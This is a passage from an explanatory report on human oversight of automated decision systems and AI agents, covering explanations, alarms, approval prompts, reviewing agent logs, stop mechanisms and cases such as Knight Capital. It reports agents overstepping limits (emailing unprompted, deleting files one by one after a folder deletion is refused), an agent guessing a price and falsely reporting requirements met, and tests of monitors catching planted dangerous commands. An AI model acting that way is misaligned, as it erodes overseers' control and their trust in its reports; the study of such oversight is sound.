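Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on expert science questions. It had no effect on deception questions, because the AI divided up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The AI's confidence on deception questions was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A supervisor of a software agent therefore can't count on the model's confidence to identify the actions that need checking.

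The participants were members of the public and the AI was a small model, GPT-5-mini, so the pattern might differ with experts or a stronger model.

### When reasoning in words does help

In one recent experiment, a language model's explanations helped students both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with an AI that was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong answers with the correct one. When students also saw the AI's written reasoning, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

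The same kind of explanation did not show this benefit on visual puzzles. Students who read the AI's reasoning corrected only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI assigned to each answer, though this difference could be due to chance. Both experiments' results are imprecise because each group had only 20 students, and the two experiments also used different models.

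These findings fit the hypothesis that explanations help when readers can check them against something in front of them. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the step that doesn't follow. A reader can also check a quotation against the web page it came from. But when a model's explanation is that a student will probably fail because of frequent absences, the reader has no way to find out whether absences matter that much.

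Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not help people answer LSAT questions, which seems to count against this hypothesis. But their explanations were at most two sentences long, so readers had little to check. One of the researchers had also written a supporting argument for every wrong answer, which may have hidden the flaws that would show in a model's own reasoning. When Cohen and colleagues reused these expert explanations, students reached 55.5%, compared with 72.5% when they saw the AI's longer reasoning.

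### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can read for important decisions, so that they do not need separate explanations. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

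An explanation may predict a system's outputs well yet rely on different facts from those the system uses. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, the reoffending score used in American courts, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

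Readable models also make it easier to see what information the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Opaque models with many inputs can also hide clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73).

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one type of readable model, the explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate contribution for each fact, adds the contributions and converts the total into a score. For the cleaner's claim, the clerk could see exactly how much the move and the irregular pay contributed. These contributions are a faithful explanation because the model calculates the score from them. The model can also include a term for a pair of facts, which would show that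 the move matters only in combination with irregular pay.

Critics reply that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables of meaningful facts, and recent comparisons mostly support her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 at screening people for heart disease, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average, 0.9188, ahead of two opaque methods at 0.9174 and 0.9168. The order differed between real and artificial data.

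However, opaque models are improving. *TabArena* (2025) finds that newer neural networks match or beat the decision-tree methods that long dominated work on tables, so opaque models may become more accurate than readable ones on some tasks. For images and free text, choosing a readable model is likely to mean a larger loss of accuracy. Rudin believes that designers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but a model that reads a claimant's letters will not fit on a page.

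A more serious objection for oversight is that people may not use a readable model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but were either readable or opaque. Participants were better at predicting the output of a readable model that had few inputs. But they were no better at following it when they should have, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

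Amsterdam tried a readable model on a task much like our agency's. Its Smart Check system used an explainable boosting machine to select welfare applications for investigation and, according to the City of Amsterdam, showed caseworkers which data had led to a flag. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city had corrected the system for bias before piloting it in 2023, and had consulted academics and welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that the system was still biased in the pilot and was no more effective than caseworkers.

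Neither result refutes Rudin's point about faithfulness. People can see what a readable model computes, but someone still has to notice when the computation is unfair or wrong. A clerk with ten minutes per file will struggle to do this, but an auditor with a week and the full set of contributions has a much better chance. For a fraud score based on tabular data, the agency should therefore ask for a readable model unless the provider can demonstrate a substantial loss of accuracy. This will mainly help the people who audit and repair the system, and clerks will still need help with individual claims.

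### Choosing by task, time and expertise

The table gives a rule of choice. It goes beyond the experiments in places, particularly for experts, whom few of them tested.

| The supervisor's task | Time | Expertise needed | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check facts about the world, such as whether income is real | Minutes | Ability to judge documents | Selected evidence for and against, without the system's verdict or reasoning |
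| Check an argument, such as whether a rule covers this claim | Minutes | Ability to follow each step unaided | Written reasoning, with the passages it relies on |
| Judge a forecast from many facts | Minutes | Experience of how such cases end | How often similar outputs were wrong, and exact weights if the model is readable |
| React to a sudden fault | Seconds | Training in the response | A tested warning and no explanation |
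| Look for faults across many cases | Days | Statistical or technical training | Feature weights, smallest changes and similar cases, in large numbers |

If a task fits two rows, the agency should prefer the one whose information the supervisor can check. A clerk deciding whether the cleaner is committing fraud could treat this as a forecast and study the weights, but the lease and payslips are more reliable evidence. The weights are still useful for finding a wrong input. If irregular pay contributed heavily to the forecast but the payslips show steady pay, the income record is probably wrong.

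The agency should not give a supervisor a row's explanation as a substitute for expertise the supervisor lacks. Someone who cannot follow a legal argument will judge it by how convincing it sounds, so the agency should send that claim to a colleague who can follow it. When time is short, cutting a long explanation to two sentences may remove the details that would expose an error. It is better to postpone the decision or, if delay would be harmful, to use a response the agency prepared in advance.

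Clerks also gain expertise with practice. New clerks may benefit from selected evidence that experienced ones would find for themselves, so the agency should check every few months whether its clerks still do better with the help than without it.

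## Designing displays, alarms and approval prompts

Evidence about a claim is useful only if a clerk notices the claim before the payment date. Nobody can read 10,000 files a day, so the screen largely determines which errors anyone can catch. The agency has to choose what the screen always shows, what sets off an alarm, what waits for a person's approval, and what the supervisor can do without leaving the screen. It makes sense to choose in that order, because a danger that is obvious on the permanent display needs no alarm, and one that a good alarm covers may need no approval prompt.

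### What to show all the time

The permanent display should show whether the system as a whole is behaving normally. For the fraud system, it could show the number of holds that day beside the usual range of 250 to 350, the number in each district, the date of the latest income data and the version in use. It should also show when each alarm last passed a test, because silence could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken.

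*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that before, during and after an intervention, the screen must make clear how people and the system share control. If a team leader suspends automatic holds in one district, everyone on the next shift should see that the suspension is still in force and who ordered it. The paper says that no empirical study has yet derived such requirements.

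A familiar layout can lead supervisors to redo the system's work instead of overseeing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports four workshops in which twelve people with grading experience supervised an AI that marked student tests. They had twenty minutes for 82 answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Most started marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One participant said they fell back on old habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

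The groups then drew the screens they would have liked. These let a reviewer sort the answers and go straight to unusual ones, or to students who had narrowly failed. One idea was to show the AI's average confidence for each type of exercise, so that reviewers would learn where it was weak. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each test and kept only a button to finish the task. Leaving it out discourages people from marking everything again, but nobody can tell afterwards whether a reviewer checked an answer or skipped it. The agency could solve that by logging which files a clerk opens. The workshops did not test whether any of these screens helps people catch more errors.

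### What should set off an alarm

Suppose the agency adds an alarm that, like the warning on faulty payments, flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions made each day are wrong, the alarm goes off 585 times a day, and about 15% of those alarms flag a wrong decision.

The alarm still saves a lot of work, because twelve clerks can check the 585 flagged files, whereas checking every file would take 200 clerks. Only ten errors remain among the 9,415 decisions without an alarm, so a clerk who read fifty of those a day would find an error about once a month. But clerks who meet five or six false alarms for every real one may stop reading carefully. If they recognise only half of the flagged errors, the detection rate falls from 90% to 45%.

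Most alarms calculate a measure of suspicion and go off when it passes a threshold, which the agency can adjust. The table shows the same alarm at four thresholds. It assumes that the measure follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones.

| Right decisions flagged | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Clerks needed | Best setting if a miss costs, in false alarms |
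|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% | 22 | 168 |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 12 | 58 |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% | 3–4 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% | 1 | 0.8 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, apply to alarms. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing an error. The alarm should go off when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

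β = (1 − p)/p × F/M.

If one decision in a hundred is wrong, (1 − p)/p is 99. If a false alarm costs €5 of a clerk's time and a missed error does €290 of harm, F/M is 1/58 and β is about 1.7, which corresponds to the 5% row. This is equivalent to saying that the alarm should go off whenever the chance of an error exceeds F/(F + M), or about one in sixty. If errors became ten times rarer and the costs stayed the same, an alarm would need evidence about ten times as strong.

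Alarm thresholds should depend on how much harm each danger could do. A wrongful hold that could make someone lose their flat deserves a more sensitive alarm than a small overpayment. The rule also treats each decision separately, although a false alarm can make a clerk less attentive to the next one. A false alarm therefore probably does more harm than wasting ten minutes of work.

Clerks have their own thresholds for suspecting an error, and many experiments have found that people adjust such thresholds too little when error rates and the consequences of mistakes change. A clerk who moves from held claims, where one in five is wrong, to paid claims, where about one in 240 is wrong, may stay almost as suspicious as before. Printing "about 15 in 100 of these alarms are real" beside the alarm would at least give the clerk the right starting point.

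Adding a detector does not always improve detection. Meyer and Kuchar measure how well a person or alarm separates errors from correct decisions by d′, the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for each. If the clerk and the alarm both have a d′ of 1, the best combination reaches about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is 2 and the clerk's is 1, the best combination reaches only 2.06, so the clerk adds almost nothing. A clerk who trusts a weak alarm too much can do worse than with no alarm, for example by taking its silence as proof that a file is sound.

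### What should wait for approval

An approval prompt stops the work until a person responds, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for irreversible or expensive actions, and more scrutiny for actions that affect other people or that the agent has not taken before. Users seem to have similar preferences. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a software agent, participants wanted no interruptions while the agent searched their files, but almost all of them disliked that it sent an email without showing it to them first.

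Approval prompts become less effective when they appear too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

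The size of the gap should be treated with caution. The testers' own files were not at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so those who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check, and its announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked. That share matters because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes, anyone could detect every error by rejecting everything. But at one customer, Gusto, only about 10% of sessions included any block, so the check cannot be blocking most commands.

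The test also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone proves little about how carefully people review them. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A plan arrives once, describes the work in terms of the user's goal, and is easy to change. Many rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, so the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

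Developers describe the same habits themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

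An approval prompt should state the effect of an action, such as "This will permanently delete 340 claim files", and whether anyone can reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

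Reviewers who see fewer and larger pieces of work may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which the researchers could not measure, but they think habituation fits the drop in comments better.

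Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. At the agency, such audits would work for held claims but not for the full stream of decisions. One in five held claims is wrong, so a clerk who caught every error would accept twenty in a row only about 1% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, the same clerk would accept twenty in a row about 82% of the time, so the run would not show that the clerk had missed errors.

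### Fewer prompts, better placed

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could avoid the burden by setting rules in advance. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

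People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. A second group used an automated reviewer that let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% with far fewer prompts. People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an assessor should not accept that feeling as evidence of control.

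People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most, but designers can control the number of prompts and how plainly they are worded.

Another approach is to place checks where they save the most work. An agent with a 2% chance of error at each step completes 30 steps without an error only 55% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that places checkpoints by weighing the time each check takes against the expected time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a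 single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. Because the model only minimises time, a step that could do lasting harm needs its own check even if the model does not place one there.

For a software agent, these findings support one approval of the plan, automated checks on routine steps, and a prompt before each irreversible step or departure from the plan. Similarly, the fraud system would start holds automatically but need a clerk's approval to continue any hold past the payment date. Clerks would have at most 300 approvals to consider on a normal day, each at the last moment when they could still prevent the harm.

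### Whether an automated check counts as human oversight

An automated check does not count as human oversight by itself. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, and the EDPS defines effective human oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An automated check improves outcomes without involving a person. Keeping the approval prompts does not make the oversight adequate if people approve them unread, because their involvement then has no positive effect on outcomes.

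The check can be part of human oversight if somebody supervises it. This person would decide what the check must block, review what it has blocked, read a random sample of what it let through, and have the power to suspend the agent. The legal requirement for people who understand the system's limits then also applies to the check, because a supervisor who does not know what the check misses cannot know where to look.

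Relying on an automated check also largely hides any loss of human skill until the check fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats the precision of the evidence about an error as the sum of baseline evidence, human skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and the automated checker's contribution. When the checker fails, human skill is most of what remains. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which is the kind of sudden handover Bainbridge warned about.

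Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given the 13.6% result, adding another approval prompt to a long series would be a poor way to do this. A scheduled review is better, with the proposed change and its effects on one screen and no need to decide within seconds.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

A supervisor who lets an agent work alone has to judge the result afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web and displayed a log of its steps with screenshots.

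The initial experiment used this ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Many participants found the log too long and repetitive to follow.

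The researchers then tried three summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the third design. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

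In the final experiment, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, but the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. Confidence rose most among people who had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

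The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A safer display would distinguish what the agent reports from what a separate check has confirmed. It should also keep the list of assumptions, which participants valued, and show what the agent looked for but could not find. In the agency, one such line might read, "Used last year's income because this year's record was missing."

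### What the supervisor can do from the same screen

A clerk who suspects an error should be able to respond easily. For a held claim, that means being able to release it, request a document, pass the file to a colleague, or report a suspected fault. A team leader also needs to be able to suspend automatic holds for a district or a type of claim. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* recommends a simple way to undo both the system's actions and the supervisor's interventions. People are likely to step in earlier if they can easily reverse a mistaken intervention.

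"Accept" and "reject" are often too few choices. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder may try to delete its files one by one. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired.

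A case from Austin, Texas, shows what can go wrong when a screen offers a person too little. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

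Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's account does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or describe what the assistant could see. Whatever the reason, the question was poorly designed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that either condition was false. If "Yes" and "No" were the only choices, someone with an unclear picture had no way to say so. The wording also did not indicate that "No" would send the car past the bus.

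A better prompt would ask only for the facts that make it safe to move, such as "Are all the red lights off and both stop arms folded?" The choices would be "Yes", "No" and "Can't tell", and only "Yes" would let the car move. The screen would add, "If you answer Yes, the car will pass the bus." It would also show live video with an enlarged view of the stop arms and a replay of the last few seconds, because a flashing light can look dark in a single picture.

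The rule for alarm thresholds explains why the car should stay put when in doubt. An unnecessary wait wastes perhaps a minute, while passing a bus as a child crosses could kill the child. If that harm were 100,000 times as great as the harm of waiting, the car should move only when the chance of active signals is below about one in 100,000. A single glance at a screen is not that reliable, so the car should move only when its own sensor readings match the person's judgment. If they differ, a second person should check or the car should keep waiting.

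Better software would reduce the need for such questions but would not replace a good prompt. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator is examining whether Waymo's software update fixed its cars' tendency to pass stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the update.

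### Judging before seeing the output

A system's output cannot influence someone who has not seen it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using more than 41,000 recorded decisions about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, an AI gives advice and a person decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study simulated the alternative by combining existing answers.

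Separate judgments made the final decision right 4.45 percentage points more often than the usual arrangement did. The overall gain arose because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the final decision was right 10.4 points more often. Separate judgments did not help to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the final decision was right 11.9 points less often.

The reason is how each arrangement settles disagreements. When the AI contradicted a person who was right, the tie-breaker sided with that person only 47% of the time. People who received the AI's advice directly kept their correct answer 80% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of disagreements.

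If the same differences applied to the agency's 300 held claims, tie-breaking would correctly decide about 25 more of the 240 fraudulent claims and about seven fewer of the 60 honest ones. This would be worthwhile only if wrongly holding an honest claim did less than about 3.5 times the harm of releasing a fraudulent one. An agency that cares most about honest claimants should have the clerk record a judgment, see the score, and then make the final decision.

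Both arrangements take a lot of staff time. Six clerks would have to read all 300 held files. If the tie-breaking rates in Berger and colleagues' data, between 22% and 49%, applied here, the agency would need one to three more clerks. Hiding the score is not enough if clerks receive only held claims, because they know that the system suspects every claimant. Mixing in an equal number of paid claims would solve this but double the reading.

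Other ways to slow acceptance take less staff time, such as keeping the "accept" button inactive until the clerk has opened the payslips, or asking for a one-line reason. The agency should apply any such requirement to both accepting and overriding, so that it does not discourage overrides. It could have clerks judge claims without seeing the score for only thirty held and thirty paid claims a day, chosen at random, which would take slightly more than one clerk. Comparing those decisions with decisions made with the score visible would show how strongly it influences clerks.

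## Building a stop that ends in a safe state

Somebody has to decide in advance what a stop button does. Suppose a team leader at the benefits agency notices at four in the afternoon that the fraud system has used last year's income records all day. Pressing the stop button might prevent new decisions but let the day's payments go out, including the wrong ones. It might freeze every payment, so that thousands of people with correct claims get nothing on the day their rent is due. Or it might shut down the scoring program while a payment program on another server keeps working through its queue.

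We can take the AI Act's undefined "safe state" to mean a condition in which the halted system causes no further unacceptable harm.

### A safe state for each phase

Whether it is safe to stop a system depends on what it is doing at the time. A driverless car can stop safely at the kerb but not on a railway crossing. A software agent that is only reading files can stop at any point, but stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither.

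The designer should therefore list the phases of operation and ask what would happen if everything stopped during each one. The agency's system scores claims during the day, queues payments and sends the queue to the bank at six. A halt during scoring does little harm if clerks can decide urgent claims by hand. Once payments are in the queue, it may be best to hold new claims and pay regular claimants the same amount as last month, correcting any differences later. After six, stopping the fraud system has no effect on that day's payments, so somebody has to call the bank.

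Many safe states are safe only for a limited time. Holding a payment may do little harm until the recipient needs the money for rent, and the longer a car stays stopped in a traffic lane, the more likely it is that a driver will fail to notice it and hit it. Designers should specify how long each safe state lasts and who takes over before it ends. If a phase of the process has no safe state, a stop button is not enough, and the supervisor needs a way to steer the process.

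### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cuts it. Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on.

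Cutting power at once gives up control of how the machine stops. In a category 0 stop, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, "motion continues until friction overcomes inertia". A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after the power goes, whereas a powered motor can brake it. A robot arm may drop what it is holding. A category 1 stop avoids these problems, but only if the controls that perform it still work. It is therefore sensible to add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the controlled stop has succeeded.

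Category 2 suits a pause in normal work. It leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the controls could restart them. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* explains that one person must be able to trigger the stop by hand. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO 13850:2006*, the 2006 edition, since replaced, did not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop is only a backup to other safety measures, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. Similarly, a stop button can limit the damage done by a software agent with too many permissions, but it is better not to grant the extra permissions.

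For software, the equivalent of power is access to anything outside the program, such as accounts, files and networks. The table applies the three categories to a machine, a decision system and a software agent.

| System | Cut power or access at once (0) | Stop under control, then cut (1) | Stop with power or access kept (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Someone has reached into its path, and its brakes lock without power | It is holding a heavy part, which it must set down first | It is waiting for the next part |
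| Fraud system | It is scoring claims from the wrong records, so the agency blocks all its outputs | It is sending payments to the bank, so it completes or withdraws the file before the agency blocks it | One score looks odd, so that claim waits while a clerk checks |
| Software agent | It has started reading private messages, so its user revokes its access | It is moving records, so it finishes or undoes the current batch before losing access | It has asked its user a question and waits for the answer |

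The ban on category 2 stops in emergencies is worth copying for software. A paused agent still has its passwords, and whatever went wrong may also affect the program that keeps it paused. A pause is fine for answering a question, but if the supervisor suspects a malfunction, the stop should end by removing the agent's access.

### A stop path outside the system

A stop command that has to pass through a faulty system may never take effect. If a user types "stop" to a software agent, the agent's program has to read the message and end its work, which it may not do while a long command is running. Revoking the agent's passwords, cutting its network connection or shutting down its computer is more reliable, because the agent needs these things but does not control them. The agency could let a team leader block outgoing payments through the bank's website, which would work even if every program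 in the agency had failed.

Factories apply the same principle. The robot manual in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes dedicated safety inputs that can take signals from sensors that detect a person, so the program that moves the arm does not have to recognise the person.

An assessor can check a stop path by tracing it from the button to the final effect and checking whether the fault that makes the stop necessary could also disable any component along the way. A shared login service or network is easy to overlook. The connection to the supervisor can also fail, and if the system is safe only while somebody watches it, that failure should trigger the stop.

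Even a reliable stop may leave many processes running or pending. If the team leader halts the fraud system in the middle of a batch, the design has to specify whether the system completes that batch or undoes it. Payments already in the queue need a separate hold, and someone has to review them before restarting, or the system will immediately do what the team leader meant to prevent. Copies of the program on other servers also need to stop, which requires an up-to-date list of them. For a software agent, the list should include any helper agents it has started and any tasks it has scheduled for later.

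Connected systems may also keep acting on outputs they received before the halt. If the fraud system has already reported a suspicion to the housing office, a claimant could lose rent support even while the fraud system is switched off. The stop procedure should therefore include telling the housing office which reports to disregard. Only a designated person should be able to restart the system, after checking that the cause of the halt is gone.

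### The time budget

A stop prevents harm only if it finishes before the harm arrives:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to halt < time until harm.

A remote supervisor might be watching a car that travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). According to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds, but typically take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. We can allow the supervisor 2.5 seconds to notice and decide, and assume another 0.75 seconds for the video to arrive, the command to travel back and the brakes to engage.

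In those 3.25 seconds the car covers about 49 metres (3.25 × 15). Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes 2.5 seconds and adds about 19 metres (15² ÷ 12), so the car needs about 68 metres to stop. If a child steps out 40 metres ahead, the car reaches the child after 2.7 seconds, before it begins to brake.

Better brakes would not help that child. If the car itself detected the child and began braking after half a second, it would stop within about 26 metres. If it relied on the supervisor, it could stop within 40 metres only at speeds below about 9.8 metres per second (35 km/h). The estimate also favours the supervisor, since the response times come from drivers who were watching the road, not a screen.

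The agency has hours instead of seconds, but it can run out of time in the same way. If the only person with authority to hold payments goes home at five, a fault that a clerk notices at half past five will reach the bank at six. Authorising a second person would solve this at almost no cost.

A software agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can react. The designer can delay the harm, for example by moving deleted files to a bin that keeps them for thirty days, so that the supervisor has time to notice the mistake.

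### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a fault in its trading software and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the stock exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked properly.

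In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying that signal activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

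In the hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these trades came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technical staff tried to find the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg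 then started on those servers too.

Anyone could see that the router was out of control without understanding its code, because 212 orders had gone in and millions were coming out. The SEC points out that Knight had no control that compared incoming with outgoing orders. With such a control, and a rule to disconnect the router as soon as the numbers diverged, staff could have looked for the cause afterwards. Disconnecting first matters even more when the supervisor cannot inspect the system and might never find the cause.

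Knight even had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account's positions, but nothing connected it to the router. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, some of them bets that prices would rise and others that they would fall. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

### Kill functions in trading

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not withdraw only a faulty algorithm's orders.

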